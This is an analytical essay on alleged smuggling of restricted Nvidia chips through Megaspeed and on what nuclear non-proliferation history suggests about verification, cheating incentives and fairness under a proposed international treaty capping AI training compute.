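Reuters reporters read 110 of Megaspeed's internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. Their account, AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), puts the contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware at $13.3 billion. Some of the largest involved Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. One entry records a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and another records an order of $1.52 billion for 440 systems. Both work out to about $3.45 million per system, so if the systems were alike, Apex's deposit covered roughly the full price of the hardware.

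A customer that pays so much in advance evidently needs the computing power badly. Both entries were amendments to an agreement to supply compute from data centres outside China. This was lawful at the time if no chips went to China and nobody bought them on a Chinese company's behalf. The records do not include the names of the final users or evidence that any hardware reached China.

Other evidence suggests that some chips may have gone missing. In 2026, Indonesian officials searched the offices of Megaspeed's local subsidiary as part of an inquiry requested by the FBI. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that they found unused server racks without the chips that should have been in them. This suggests that the chips were never installed there, but it doesn't show where they went. When the US government blacklisted Apex, Megaspeed and five related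 companies in late November 2026, it cited a "significant risk" of diversion. *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out that the government did not state in the rule that a diversion took place. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026) reports that Alibaba calls the listing of Apex "erroneous" and promises to fight it.

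Commercial need explains the demand whether or not the chips stayed in Southeast Asia. It also explains why Chinese companies spent billions renting computing power while that was legal, since a company that wanted to train AI models would take whatever computing power it could get. It would gain little from paying for a lawful alternative if its aim were to defy an unfair rule.

Some Chinese-owned companies buy advanced chips inside the United States. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) summarises a CBS News investigation that found several of them had leased or sold such chips to companies in Southeast Asia. These deals also look commercial, though Chinese ownership alone does not show who ended up using the chips or whether anyone broke the law.

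### Military demand and state direction

The US government justifies the controls mainly by the danger that advanced chips will strengthen China's armed forces. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) gives the clearest sign of demand from public bodies. These purchases do not establish a military motive, because a university may want chips for ordinary research, military projects or both. They also do not show that anyone in Beijing directed the universities to buy the chips.

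One of Megaspeed's suppliers, the Californian server maker Aivres, has ownership ties to Inspur. The United States blacklisted Inspur in 2023 for allegedly acquiring American technology to support China's military modernisation. These ties link Megaspeed to a company with alleged military customers, but none of the published contracts shows a chip going to the Chinese armed forces.

CNN published the judgement that it is "incredibly hard" to look at Megaspeed and not see "a Chinese state-sponsored network". *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026) traces links through a web of companies to past Chinese state investment. But state money is common in Chinese business, and an investor does not necessarily direct what a company buys. Reuters could not verify alleged links between Megaspeed's former head and the Chinese government, which calls the accusations a smear.

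Beijing's known policy isn't clear evidence of state-backed smuggling either. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that Washington allowed, because they wanted customers for Chinese ones. Beijing could still tolerate smuggling of better chips, especially for military laboratories. Proving that the state organised the smuggling would require orders, payments or testimony from inside it, and no such evidence is public.

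### How many chips, and whose cases

Estimates of the number of diverted chips vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as the middle figure. The Tom's Hardware article *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* reports that Megaspeed's former head helped move 240,000 chips into China, mostly H100s and H200s.

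The Megaspeed figure is an allegation about one network over about three years. Dividing the reported $7.5 billion by 240,000 chips gives about $31,000 per chip, a plausible price for an H100. This is only weak confirmation of the two numbers, because someone may have calculated one from the other.

At the same price, the $974 million in Faisal's four cases would buy about 31,000 chips, and the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case about 80,000. The true numbers are probably lower, because servers contain other expensive parts. If the middle estimate for 2024 is roughly right, prosecutors have charged people over only a minority of the chips smuggled since the controls began.

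The prosecutions are also an uneven sample, because officials chose which cases to pursue. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* quotes a source who said cases "died inside Commerce", and reports that the department's investigators turned to the FBI. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* cites former officials who allege that the department, under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, failed to act on evidence. If they are right, the cases that never reached court may differ from those that did. Cases involving large companies or foreign governments would be the most awkward to bring and the most likely to reveal a motive other than a smuggler's profit.

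### China's complaint

The Chinese government strongly objects to the controls. On 17 November 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the remote-access rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Guo accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and unjustifiably suppressing China's high-tech industries. The commerce ministry made similar charges the same day and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

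This is partly a fairness grievance, since both ministries say the United States abuses its power over other countries' trade. But they appealed to market rules, Chinese companies' "legitimate rights and interests" and understandings between the two presidents, rather than asking for limits that would bind American and Chinese companies equally. They were therefore also accusing Washington of breaking a bargain.

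Neither ministry defended evasion as a fair response to an unfair rule. China denied the accusations about Megaspeed, much as Iraq in 1991 denied having anything to hide. A government would be expected to deny such accusations whether it was innocent or guilty, but the denial means Beijing has not publicly used the grievance to excuse smuggling.

Beijing has openly responded by retaliating and bargaining. In late September 2025 the United States introduced its Affiliates Rule, which extended the export blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. Ten days later China announced wide export controls on rare earths, metals that many industries need for magnets and electronics. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, the two sides suspended both measures for a year, which Squire Patton Boggs, another law firm, describes as an exchange. China could apply pressure legally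 and effectively, so it did not need smuggling to express its anger.

Domestic chipmaking is the other main response. The controls gave China a stronger reason to replace American chips, but it set up its national semiconductor investment fund in 2014, eight years before the controls began. The government already wanted to depend less on foreign suppliers, for reasons including security, industrial ambition and status.

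Dates are less helpful for separating need from resentment among smugglers and their customers, because Chinese anger at the controls began when they were introduced, and smuggling to avoid them could not have started earlier. The relaxation of January 2026, which let buyers get the H200 with a licence, is a better test. If buyers simply need chips, H200 smuggling should have fallen afterwards, even though the rules still treat China less favourably than other countries. If they resent the controls, it should have fallen less, because the licence still depends on American approval. The available counts are too rough to show what happened.

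### Countries in the lower tiers

The AI Diffusion Rule gave many other countries a complaint similar to the one about the Non-Proliferation Treaty's two tiers. The rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), let 18 close US partners buy advanced chips almost freely but set limits for most of the world. Ten of the European Union's 27 members were in this top tier. The European Commission objected that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and that all its members should be able to buy chips without limits.

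The complaint led to lobbying, and Morrison Foerster says BIS abandoned the rule amid protests from America's partners and from industry. The change of president in January 2025 and the chip companies' opposition probably mattered at least as much as foreign governments' objections. Nobody could have evaded the limits, because BIS dropped the rule before companies had to comply with most of it.

The known diversion cases in Southeast Asia also have little to do with that grievance. The chips allegedly went to Chinese customers, and nobody has accused the governments of Malaysia or Singapore of smuggling chips to evade limits on their own countries. Local companies made money as intermediaries, and might have done so under any rule that kept a large neighbouring market short of chips.

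Resentment could still have an indirect effect by making these governments less willing to help enforce American rules. So far they have mostly helped. Indonesia searched Megaspeed's subsidiary, and Singaporean officials joined an on-site inspection of the parent company. Malaysia's trade ministry said in November 2026 that it was checking whether companies had re-exported chips.

The same governments responded mildly to the licence requirement that BIS imposed on them that month, although it treats American companies in their countries better than local ones. Singapore said it does not condone companies using their association with it to get around other countries' laws. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce said the country did not want to be a hub for sending these goods on to China. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry about the effects. None of these statements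 called the rule discriminatory. But all these countries want American chips and investment, so their public restraint is weak evidence of what officials think privately.

The best-documented weakness in enforcement is within the US government. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the Commerce Department as rushing to appear tough after accounts that it had knowingly ignored smuggling. Foreign resentment has no obvious part in that failure. But the new licence requirement is only a few weeks old, and foreign governments and companies have until 19 January 2027 to send their objections to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

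## What the nuclear record implies for a treaty limiting AI compute

No treaty yet limits AI training or data centres, but researchers have drafted several. Unlike the American chip controls, such a treaty would depend on its members' promises. Members could violate it in secret or withdraw, as some did under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and the nuclear record helps to predict which of them would cheat.

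### Two draft agreements

The fullest draft of such a treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants to delay superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, until developers can build it safely. The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs, and measures clusters of chips against Nvidia's H100.

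| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Owning a cluster equal to more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) | Allowed only in a declared, monitored facility |

Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about three times the computation the draft would allow. Governments would have 120 days to list their larger clusters and move them into declared sites. Inspectors would use cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared computations to check what the chips were doing. A member that suspected a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours of approval.

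The draft's caps would bind the United States and China along with everyone else, so neither would have a privilege like the five recognised nuclear powers' right to their arsenals. But the two countries would have more control than other members, because they would start as the only members of the executive council and would receive all the inspection data. A challenge inspection would need the council's unanimous approval, so each of them could apparently block one on its own territory, which no other member country could do.

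*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes building some of the limits into the chips. Hardware would stop a training run that reached the compute cap, and owners would need licences to keep their chips working. A global registry would track the chips, and export controls and production quotas would limit the supply. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists this proposal's cap as 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the other draft's.

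Many of these chip-based checks do not exist yet. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates 20 mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least developed. It cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and four more years to become widespread. Locked chips might also put a compliant state at a disadvantage. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that a state that had secretly learned to defeat the restrictions could gain a lead while its rival was still unlocking its own chips.

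### What inspectors could miss

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews inspection under non-proliferation treaties, US–Soviet arms limits and nuclear test bans. The strongest inspection system for each type of treaty has had no known major failure. The IAEA's older system repeatedly missed undeclared sites, including Iraq's. The strongest systems' record is encouraging, but few states have tried to cheat them, and the record omits any violations that went undetected.

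Baker concludes that governments could manage the foreseeable problems of checking large-scale AI training if they prepared in time. They would need ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and they would need to start with a limited system they could expand later, since every strong nuclear system grew out of a weaker one.

Undeclared sites would again be the weak point. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container that looks ordinary from outside. If a state tries to hide them, even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could escape notice.

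Clusters far smaller than these could break the first draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach it. At the same efficiency, 100 would need about four months, 1,000 about 12 days and 10,000 little more than a day. A cluster too small for satellites to recognise could therefore break the cap many times a year. Inspectors would have to rely on tracing chips from the factory and on whistleblowers, to whom the draft offers asylum. Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips might remain unaccounted for.

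The task would also get harder with time. Scher and colleagues cite a finding that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of AI ability by two-thirds each year. Their draft therefore restricts some AI research as well. Nuclear inspectors have never faced a comparable problem, because the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not fall this way.

### Fear of a rival's secret lead

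The serious violators of the NPT all had dangerous enemies. Under a compute treaty, the comparable danger is that a rival secretly gets ahead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this danger for a leading and a following country, partly to test AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In that scenario, which is a recommendation rather than a prediction, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause AI development in 2035 and resume it in 2040.

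The table gives the value of each outcome to a country in Gan's main example.

| | Rival complies | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Country complies | 2.5 | 0.6, or 1.0 if it finds out in time to respond |
| Country cheats | 3.2, or 1.0 if the rival finds out in time | 1.0 |

Gan chose these values for illustration. If a country is sure that its rival complies, a 32 per cent chance of timely discovery is enough to deter it from cheating, because cheating then yields about 2.5 on average, the same as complying.

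A country that suspects its rival of cheating has more reason to cheat. Suppose that each side has a 40 per cent chance of discovering the other's cheating in time. If the rival complies, cheating yields 2.32 on average and complying yields 2.5. If the rival cheats, cheating yields 1.0 and complying yields 0.76. A country with Gan's values would therefore do better to cheat if it thought its rival was more than about 43 per cent likely to be cheating. If the chance of discovery were 60 per cent, that threshold would rise to about 79 per cent. Better monitoring deters cheating and also makes it less dangerous to comply.

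The time available to respond to cheating shrinks during a pause. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months of secret work to catch a leader that had stopped. But both countries keep adding chips, so after two years of pause the follower would need less than six months. Shorter warning requires closer monitoring, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to either country. That date depends on invented inputs, and if monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement would fail from the start. But warning time can shrink in a real agreement too. Iran moved closer to a bomb by enriching uranium at declared, inspected plants.

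The link between threat and cheating therefore applies to an AI compute treaty too, as does the difference between defensive and offensive motives. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) argues that a country which expects a lasting advantage from its lead has little reason to accept any monitoring. A promise not to attack such a country would not remove its motive, just as it would not have removed Saddam's, because he planned to fight under the cover of a bomb.

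### What might keep frightened countries in

Japan and South Korea faced nuclear-armed enemies and stayed in the NPT under American protection. A similar arrangement could work for middle powers if an ally promised to defend them and to share the AI systems they needed for their own defence, but not for the United States or China, because neither has a stronger ally. Unlike the NPT, a compute treaty would have to restrain the strongest states first, and the US–Soviet arms limits are a better precedent for doing that.

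Assurances would transfer less well to an AI treaty, because other governments broke promises they had made to Libya and Ukraine. A promise not to exploit a lead in AI would be at least as hard to trust. Evidence that the rival had no secret lead would be more useful, and that again depends on monitoring.

Several proposals offer benefits as a reason to join. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that states will take part to keep their access to advanced chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a plan in which countries that meet international standards would restrict their trade in AI products with countries that do not. The nuclear record suggests that benefits do more to get states to sign a treaty than to make them comply with it, since Libya and North Korea both joined the NPT largely to get reactors and then violated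 it. Compute may give suppliers more lasting influence. AI chips are useful for only a few years, so a country that wants to keep up must go on buying them.

### Attack and exit

Iran complains that Israel and the United States bombed sites that were open to inspectors. The draft by Scher and colleagues would explicitly allow attacks on members as well as non-members. As a last resort, a member could sabotage or bomb another state's chips if it had credible evidence that the state was trying to build superintelligence. The other members would agree not to retaliate, and the council would review the attack afterwards.

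Each member would also have to register the location, type and number of chips in its larger clusters, and the United States and China would see the whole register. A government that feared either country would in effect be giving it a list of targets, the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) even asks whether countries should agree not to put data centres in bunkers or submarines, so that rivals could be more confident that nobody was developing AI in hidden or protected sites.

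*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues instead that openness makes sabotage and pre-emptive attack less likely. That is plausible when a rival mainly fears what it cannot see. But inspections did not prevent attacks on Iraq's Osirak reactor or Iran's declared plants, because Israel distrusted both governments' long-term plans.

Inspectors of data centres would also learn more than they needed to. Daley points out that the same cluster may do commercial, intelligence and military work, and that monitoring it could show how quickly a country can mobilise its compute. He wants inspected countries to be able to check what information inspectors collect and keep. What counts as enough access is a political choice. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Neither number came from a seismological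 calculation. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

The rules for leaving the treaty would matter too. Iran already has reason to fear the NPT's three-month notice period. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice, during which the departing country would have to give up or disable its larger clusters, and it could still be attacked afterwards. A government that wanted to use its chips freely would gain nothing from leaving on these terms, so it would probably cheat in secret or ignore the exit rules.

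Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests four months' notice of withdrawal, about as long as the fastest construction of a leading data centre has taken. That would give members time to respond if a country outside the treaty began to catch up. Finke also assumes that no member can switch off another's chips, in which case a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation.

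### Where compute differs from the bomb

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison say that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect, develops quickly and owes much to private companies, and that people disagree about its dangers. Hatz replies that the comparison can still be useful where the two technologies differ, because it shows which nuclear policies would fail for AI. Three of the differences could make fairness matter more than it did under the NPT.

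The most important difference between compute and nuclear weapons is that compute earns money. A country without nuclear weapons can run its hospitals and factories normally, but one without advanced chips may lose whole industries to foreign competitors. The nearest nuclear equivalent is the complaint Iran pressed hardest, about civilian technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large chip importers that could resent limits. A country would miss the income even if everyone faced the same limit, so the loss is not itself a fairness grievance. But it gives an aggrieved government something to gain by cheating, which most critics of the NPT's two-tier structure never had.

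Companies can also cheat without their governments' involvement. The known chip smugglers seem to have wanted money, and they would still want it under a treaty. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires each government to prevent violations within its jurisdiction, but a government that thought the treaty unfair could search less hard for smugglers and enforce the treaty slowly without openly breaking it.

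The third difference is that tracing chips would require help from the many countries they pass through. Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia have mostly cooperated with the American controls so far. They might be less willing if a treaty left them with most of the paperwork and gave privileges to the United States and China. This is the indirect effect that Knopf describes, and it could be stronger here than in the nuclear case.

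Concentrated chip supply would make a compute treaty harder to violate. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features, and three firms make the high-speed memory. If the few governments with authority over these companies cooperate, resentful governments elsewhere can do little to obtain large numbers of chips. Uranium, by contrast, is available in many countries, and North Korea used its own. The advantage may not last, because China is developing its own suppliers, and Ansari warns that production could spread before the necessary chip-based checks are ready.

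### Two countries and five measures

Two invented countries show what different measures can achieve. One has a hostile rival that may be secretly ahead in AI. The other has no dangerous enemy, but the cap costs it income and it resents the council's privileges. Both follow the decision rule from the earlier example. Cheating costs 10, the chance of detection is 0.4 and the penalty is 100, so the threshold is 10 + (0.4 × 100) = 50. The total compared with this threshold is the sum of a country's security gain, income gain and grievance.

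| Measure | Threshold | Threatened country | Aggrieved country |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 60 + 5 + 0 = 65, cheats | 0 + 40 + 15 = 55, cheats |
| Chance of detection rises to 0.5 | 60 | 45 + 5 + 0 = 50, complies | 0 + 40 + 15 = 55, complies |
| Penalty rises to 125 | 60 | 60 + 5 + 0 = 65, cheats | 0 + 40 + 15 = 55, complies |
| Believable security assurances | 50 | 30 + 5 + 0 = 35, complies | 0 + 40 + 15 = 55, cheats |
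| Access to foreign AI services | 50 | 60 + 0 + 0 = 60, cheats | 0 + 10 + 15 = 25, complies |
| Equal rules | 50 | 60 + 5 + 0 = 65, cheats | 0 + 40 + 0 = 40, complies |

Better detection is the only measure that changes the decisions of both the threatened country and the aggrieved one. It influences the threatened country more than a heavier penalty does because the same inspectors also watch its rival, which reduces the security gain from 60 to 45 in the example. Assurances affect only the threatened country's decision, and equal rules affect only the aggrieved country's.

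Equal rules succeed here because the aggrieved country is only slightly over the threshold. If the cap cost it 60 in income, it would cheat even under equal rules, but access to AI services that replaced most of the lost income would still be enough to make it comply. If the cap cost it nothing, its gain from cheating would be 15 and it would comply without extra measures, as Mexico and Indonesia have done under the NPT.

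Other members can also punish cheating by withdrawing access to services. If a country caught cheating lost services worth another 30, the threshold would be 62. The threatened country, whose gain is 60 once it has access, would then comply as well.

### Equal rules or security incentives

Supporters of equal rules can point to the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear work under an international organisation. Hatz cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They warn that rivals will see an AI agreement as unfair if it locks in one country's lead. The Soviet Union also wanted its own bomb, so the plan's failure does not prove that fairer terms would have succeeded. But the warning is plausible for a treaty that China would have to sign while its AI companies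 were behind. Hatz also reports the criticism that a club of technologically advanced states would deepen global inequality, as critics say the nuclear regime has done.

The NPT record better supports the view that security incentives are enough, since nearly all the treaty's aggrieved members have complied. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. On this view, a compute treaty has to wait until the United States and China fear an AI race more than they hope to win it, and offering other countries more equal terms would not make that happen sooner.

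For the United States and China, the security argument is more convincing than the fairness argument. Other countries' lack of a seat on the council is unlikely to make either of them cheat, but each has good reason to cheat if it cannot see what the other is doing. For countries that trade or host chips, fairness deserves more weight than it had in the nuclear case, mainly because they could lose income and the treaty could lose their help with enforcement. Access to AI services would probably help them more than a vote. Giving more countries a veto would also slow down the council, which Scher and colleagues keep small so that it can act quickly.

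If the United States and China gave up the power to block challenge inspections on their own territory, other members would have one less reason to resent the treaty. The two countries would also be more likely to find each other's hidden data centres.
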